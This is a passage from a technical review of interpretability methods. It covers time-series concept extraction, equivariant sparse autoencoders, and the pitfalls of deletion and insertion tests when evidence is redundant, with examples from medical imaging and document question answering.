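*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) clusters the network's internal responses instead of importance scores. The method takes the feature maps of several layers, stretches each to the length of the input, and stacks them, so that every time step has one long list of responses. It then clusters these lists over at least 2,560 series. Each cluster is a "concept", a type of segment that the network encodes similarly. Unlike shapelets, these concepts come from the classifier itself. A redundant copy of a pattern also falls in the right cluster, because its responses are the same whether or not the output depends on them.

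An earlier method, MultiVISION, instead cuts out the whole receptive field of each strongly responding unit and clusters those pieces. In a ten-block InceptionTime network, a common design for time series, the receptive field is 343 steps long, so a piece cut from a shorter series can be the entire input. ECLAD-ts avoids this by working with individual time steps, but like class activation maps, it assumes that a response is at the same time step as its cause.

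Holzapfel and colleagues use gradients to score a concept's importance. They measure how strongly each time step affects the differences between the class outputs, sum this over the concept's steps, and average over the series that contain it. In one synthetic test, one class had a short shape on a square-wave background and the other had only the background. The networks classified every validation series correctly. ECLAD-ts found separate concepts for the shape and the background, but gave the background a higher importance score. Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on whether the background is uninterrupted.

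This interpretation may be right, but the score adds up gradients over time steps, so a background can outrank a shape simply because it is longer. An insertion test would be more convincing. If the networks only detect an uninterrupted background, any interruption should have the same effect as the original shape.

In real recordings of hand movements, where the task is to tell whether an actor is holding a prop gun, the method picked out the extra lift when the gun is drawn and the overshoot when an empty hand drops. People who know the dataset consider these the decisive movements.

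### Sparse autoencoders with built-in symmetry

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the internal responses of another network as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. In a convolutional layer, the same dictionary can work at every location, so a pattern activates the same features wherever it appears, as long as the layer is equivariant. But ordinary convolutions do not share weights across rotations, so a rotated shape can produce quite different responses, and the autoencoder may need a separate feature for each orientation.

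Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the pattern from its orientation. If $\psi(x)$ is the list of responses to the input $x$ and $D_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, they assume that

$$\psi(x)=\sum_j z_j(x)\,D_j,\qquad \psi(gx)=\sum_j z_j(x)\,\rho(g)\,D_j.$$

When the symmetry $g$ transforms the input, the strengths $z_j$ stay the same and a matrix $\rho(g)$ transforms the directions. Training encourages the autoencoder to produce the same strengths for an image and its rotated copies. A separate step learns the matrix from pairs of original and rotated images.

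For quarter turns and reflections of simple shapes, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variation in the responses of three kinds of network. For a network trained on blood cells, they explained 88% to 89%, compared with 78% to 81% for assuming that the responses do not change. Erdogan and Lucic then trained simple classifiers on the features from each autoencoder they tested. On shapes, galaxies and blood cells, features from the equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate classifiers, although on galaxies and blood cells these autoencoders generally reproduced the original responses less accurately than ordinary ones.

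A feature that helps to classify images shows that the network encodes a pattern, as Zeiler and Fergus's network encoded the text on a car, but it doesn't show that the network's output depends on that pattern. Removing the feature from the internal responses, or inserting its pattern into new images, would test whether the network uses it.

The built-in invariance can also hide a real difference. In the blood-cell network, the learned matrices did not account for 11% to 12% of the variation in the responses. The invariant strengths leave out this remainder, so they may miss the cause if the network recognises a cell less reliably in some orientations.

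## Deletion tests and how the maps are misread

Two explanation methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, and researchers usually decide which to trust with a deletion test. They remove locations from the input, highest score first, and run the network after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the locations in the same order, so a larger area is better.

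Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in their 2018 paper introducing RISE, and they are still standard. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to a vision-language model and records the result after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred copy. It also states the assumption behind deletion, that removing the pixels most relevant to a class should significantly reduce that class's score. This assumption can be false when a pattern repeats.

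### How the tests score signal B

Signal B has runs of three ones at positions 3 to 5 and 9 to 11. With max pooling, the Shapley map correctly gives all six ones the same score, but the tests require an order, so the ties must be broken. The table shows the average output over the twelve steps of each test, with a baseline of 0. Each order starts with the listed positions, and the rest follow in numerical order.

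| What the map marks | First positions in the order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs, one run first | 3, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Both runs, alternating | 3, 9, 4, 10, 5, 11 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| The first run only | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The centre of each run only | 4, 10 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Nothing | none | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first two rows come from the same map. Removing one run first leaves the output at 1 until the fourth removal damages the other run. Alternating between the runs breaks both within two steps, which improves the deletion score but worsens the insertion score, because insertion then takes longer to complete a run.

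Two faulty maps also get the best possible score on one test each. The map that marks only the two centres scores 0.08 on deletion, the lowest any order can reach, even though it leaves out four of the six ones. The map that misses the entire second run scores 0.83 on insertion, the highest any order can reach.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score helps, since the first two rows then both get 0.58 and the map that misses a run gets only 0.17. But the result can range from 0.50 to 0.67 depending on how the six tied positions are ordered, and the map of the two centres also gets 0.50. Averaging over random orders of the tied positions would at least stop their numbering from affecting the result.

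Deletion tests are not an independent check on a single-location map because they perturb the input in the same way. The first point on a deletion curve is the output after removing only the top-ranked location. If redundancy makes the map blank, it also makes the start of the curve flat.

Deletion scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, no removal can break a run, so every map of signal A, good or bad, gets a deletion score of 1.

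### Class-dependent perturbation effects

Suppose the toy model classifies signals as "run" or "no run". Replacing values with 0 cannot create a run, so a deletion test that uses 0 never changes the output for a "no run" signal. If the test uses 1 instead, the output for a "run" signal never changes, because adding 1s cannot destroy a run. Either choice makes the test useless for evaluating the maps of one class.

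Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found a similar asymmetry in trained networks. They used the degradation score, which compares two orders of removal:

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least}}-q_i^{\text{most}}\big).$$

Here $q_i^{\text{most}}$ is the probability of the class after $i$ removals when the most relevant time steps are removed first, and $q_i^{\text{least}}$ is the same probability when the least relevant are removed first. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a useless map should get about 0. The experiments covered five explanation methods on a ResNet and an InceptionTime network, with four datasets and up to 300 recordings per class.

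To expose differences between two classes, they subtract half the gap between the class averages:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\tfrac12\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big|.$$

If both classes contribute the same number of recordings, this is the lower of the two class averages, so the published figures give both. The table shows this for occlusion maps of InceptionTime, with zero as the replacement value.

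| Data | Overall average | Lower class average | Higher class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

The good overall averages come almost entirely from one class. Changing the replacement value did not fix this. Of the nine constants tested from −2 to 2, 0.5 was often the best for FordA and FordB, but on FordB it raised the average for the lower-scoring class only from 0.015 to 0.039.

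Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate particular values with particular classes, so a replacement can reinforce the prediction it was supposed to weaken. The toy model suggests that one class may also be the default, which the network predicts when it finds no evidence for the other, so there is little to delete. In both cases, it makes sense to follow Baer and colleagues' advice to report results per class and to try replacements that push the output towards different classes.

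In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), the same team planted a pattern at a known, randomly chosen place in each series. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. Maps overlapped better with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six of eight. For example, with occlusion maps of a ResNet, the overlap score was 0.68 for a tall sine wave and 0.31 for a low one, while the degradation scores with zero replacement were 0.23 and 0.56.

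This is strong evidence that the two measures disagree, but it does not show which is wrong. A network may use only the edges of a planted pattern, in which case a faithful map should not cover all of it. Once the whole pattern is removed, the series is pure noise, and neither class included such series during training. Each series also had only one planted pattern, so the experiments do not test redundancy. Baer and colleagues leave series with several patterns to future work.

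### Training the network on perturbed inputs

A deletion test shows the network images unlike those it was trained on, so the output may fall because the images are unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, tried to remove this problem by training on similar images, with random pixels and small random squares set to zero in about half of the batches. They then measured the area between two curves, one from removing the least important pixels first and the other from removing the most important first.

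The next table gives this area for a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of food. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and its squared version squares the gradients before averaging them.

| Order of pixels | Ordinary training | Training with masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
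| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Of the three methods in the table, signed Integrated Gradients went from worst to best. Signed maps rank evidence against the class lowest, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels should raise the score. This happened only in the network trained on masked images. In the ordinary network the score fell immediately, probably because the damage from masking outweighed the benefit of removing that evidence.

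Training on pictures with missing parts lowered the network's accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5%. The larger drawback is that the maps being tested now come from a different network. The training also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. The network may well learn to rely on more substitutes for missing parts, which would make the removal of any one part even less informative.

Brocki and Chung contrast their method with ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new network on what remains. They object that this measures how much useful information is left, which can differ from what the original network used. For example, if every image contains two copies of a pattern and ROAR deletes one, the new network can learn from the other, and its accuracy may hardly change.

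In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared maps of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They either replaced patches with black, white or the scan's minimum value, or blocked the attention layers from using them, which needs no replacement value. With black patches, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished Grad-CAM from a random order. With blocked attention, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The difference is probably because the black value lay far outside the range of real scans.

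Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. This is less convincing for the two best methods, which differed by at most 0.01 and had overlapping confidence intervals. Blocking attention is a sensible choice for transformers, but convolutional networks have no equivalent. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores but warns that both tests use inputs unlike the model's training data.

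### Ground truth from the architecture

Another way to judge a map is to build a network in which some parts of the input cannot affect the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses the same kind of four-photograph grid as the DAVE tests and scores each map by the share of positive attribution in the correct quarter. In an ordinary network, all four photographs can influence every class score. If a map for one breed of dog also marks a dog of another breed, the map may be right, because the network may have used both dogs.

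Their DiFull test removes this ambiguity by running the convolutional layers on each photograph separately and giving each photograph its own classification head. Any attribution outside the correct quarter is then certainly an error. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the pooling and the heads, so filters near a border can still cover a little of the neighbouring photograph.

Rao and colleagues tested VGG11 and ResNet18 with 2,000 maps per method. Gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. RISE, with 1,000 random masks, gave noisy maps for about half of the grids, because a disconnected photograph gets credit whenever a mask leaves it visible together with the connected one.

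The grids contained two different photographs of the same class, in opposite corners. Only one was connected to the score, but Grad-CAM marked both because it averages the gradient over all locations.

This test shows whether a method marks a copy that the network cannot use, but not whether it misses one of two copies that the network does use. Single-location removal passes DiFull because it reports only changes in the output, which is also why it gives a blank map for signal B. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test also cannot evaluate how a method distributes attribution within the correct quarter.

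Occluding one part of an input at a time can miss redundant evidence. If the same network scored two identical photographs and the final score were the larger of the two, either photograph would be sufficient for that score and neither would be necessary. A map meant to show all the evidence should then mark both equally, but occluding one photograph at a time would mark neither.

### Benchmarks with duplicate evidence

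Most recent tests with duplicates use documents and text. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (*One Fact, Many Places*, 2026) studied questions about long reports in which the same fact appears more than once, for example in a chart and in a sentence about it. They gave each model six pages that included a copy of the fact, then masked either the passage the benchmark lists as evidence or every copy they had found.

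| Model | Questions answered correctly without masks | Still correct with the listed passage masked | Still correct with all known copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking one passage did not change the answer, but masking all the copies made it wrong. Masking random lines of the same total area had this effect far less often. The test design carries over to images, but the percentages do not, because the samples are small and the models are not convolutional classifiers.

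Yuan and colleagues separate three easily confused questions: whether a region is necessary, whether the answer depends on a repeated fact, and which copy of that fact the model used. Masking one copy tests necessity, and masking all of them tests dependence. Masking cannot identify the copy the model used, but in a network with max pooling the feature map can, because it shows which location had the largest response.

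They also found that using masking to build a benchmark can filter out the hard cases. DocAttriBench, which uses masking to choose its correct answers, kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with copies. A method that handles copies badly could therefore score higher on the benchmark than it should.

Researchers disagree about how much credit an explanation should give to duplicated evidence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) credits only what the rest of the prompt cannot replace, and treats credit for duplicated text as a fault. By that standard, the blank map for signal B is correct. *MCIR* (2026) adds near-copies of a feature and favours methods that keep the credit on the original, but concedes that identical copies are indistinguishable without a tie rule or outside information. In a network with shared weights and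 max pooling, neither run in signal B is the original, so this kind of test would require choosing one arbitrarily. A benchmark score for duplicates is hard to interpret unless the benchmark's designers state whether the map should show only necessary evidence or all usable evidence.

### A blank area taken as unused evidence

The same confusion occurs when people read maps in practice. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* used gradient maps to examine networks that diagnose lung scans. It reports that the networks responded to hazy patches and nodules but "did not respond to dorsal consolidation or pleural effusion" (dense lung tissue at the back and fluid around the lung). In 2026, *LungCraft* likewise inferred from Grad-CAM maps centred on tumours that its model focused less on the spine and the space between the lungs.

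These conclusions may be correct, but the maps can't establish them. If the hazy patches alone bring the network's confidence close to its maximum, the dense tissue can have almost no gradient even if it would be sufficient for the same prediction without the patches.

The check is to run the network on the original scan and on copies without the dense tissue, without the hazy patches, and without both. If removing the dense tissue changes the output only when the hazy patches are also gone, the network can use the tissue as a substitute for them. A third finding could still mask the effect, so it also helps to cover every finding except the dense tissue. If the output is then higher than when every finding is covered, that would show that the tissue counts as evidence by itself.

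### One bright copy taken as the only evidence

One question in Yuan and colleagues' study asks for a percentage from a survey about mudslinging in election campaigns. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the evidence for the answer, 92%. The same number also appears in the text of page 7 and twice on page 34. A model that cites page 34 has found good evidence, but the benchmark marks the citation as wrong.

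An image map can mislead in the same way. When two copies of an object had responses of 0.9 and 0.8 under max pooling, the single-location map showed only the stronger one. Covering the stronger copy and recomputing the map reveals the other, whose effect rises from 0 to 0.8. Repeating this until the output collapses reveals the substitutes one after another, but each round requires computing a full map.

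Finding the copies first and removing them together is faster. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the masked passage, search the document for possible copies, and check whether each one states the same fact. Masking the passages that did lowered the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% for three models. The detector still missed nearly half of the pages with copies, so an answer may survive only because the search was incomplete. In a convolutional network, similar internal responses at different locations would be natural candidates for copies.

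### A bright place taken as dependence on that place

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found highlights on tubes, heart-monitor wires and written annotations. The text says that these highlights "possibly" represent reliance on shortcuts, but the heading above it omits "possibly". A gradient map shows only that small changes in the highlighted areas would affect the output. Grad-CAM can even highlight areas that the network can't use.

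*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a better test for such annotations. The researchers took pairs of X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped the text markers. If the network relies on the markers, its output for the negative image should move towards positive. They compared this change with the changes from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size, because the edges of a pasted patch could also affect the output.

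Moving the marker to another corner of the same image tests whether its location matters as well as its presence. If the output stays the same, the network depends on the marker but not on that corner. A less obvious case from the same study is the shoulders, which tended to lie at the upper border in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Their position could itself be the cue. Shifting the whole image while keeping the shoulders in view would test this.

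*RoentMod* (2026) adds an artificial disease to a normal chest X-ray and records how the network's prediction for each condition changes. If adding one disease raises the score for another that does not usually accompany it, the network probably uses a shortcut. The study first discarded generated images that readers judged unrealistic or that showed an unintended disease.

### Different maps taken as different reasons

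When Crabbé and van der Schaar shifted an image of a T-shirt, its Gradient SHAP map changed although the network's prediction did not. A reader might wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the shirt by its collar in one picture and by its sleeve in the other.

Before drawing such a conclusion, it helps to run the explanation twice on the unshifted picture to check for sampling noise. The next check is to change the baseline to one that the shift leaves unchanged, such as a uniform colour, and compute single-location maps for both pictures. If the network is exactly invariant, these maps must match once one is shifted back, so the original difference came from the explanation method.

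If the maps still differ, the network is not exactly invariant. The difference may be real even when the two predictions agree, as it was for the run of four ones in the toy model with a stride of 2. Running the network on the altered inputs, as well as the two original pictures, shows whether it is real.
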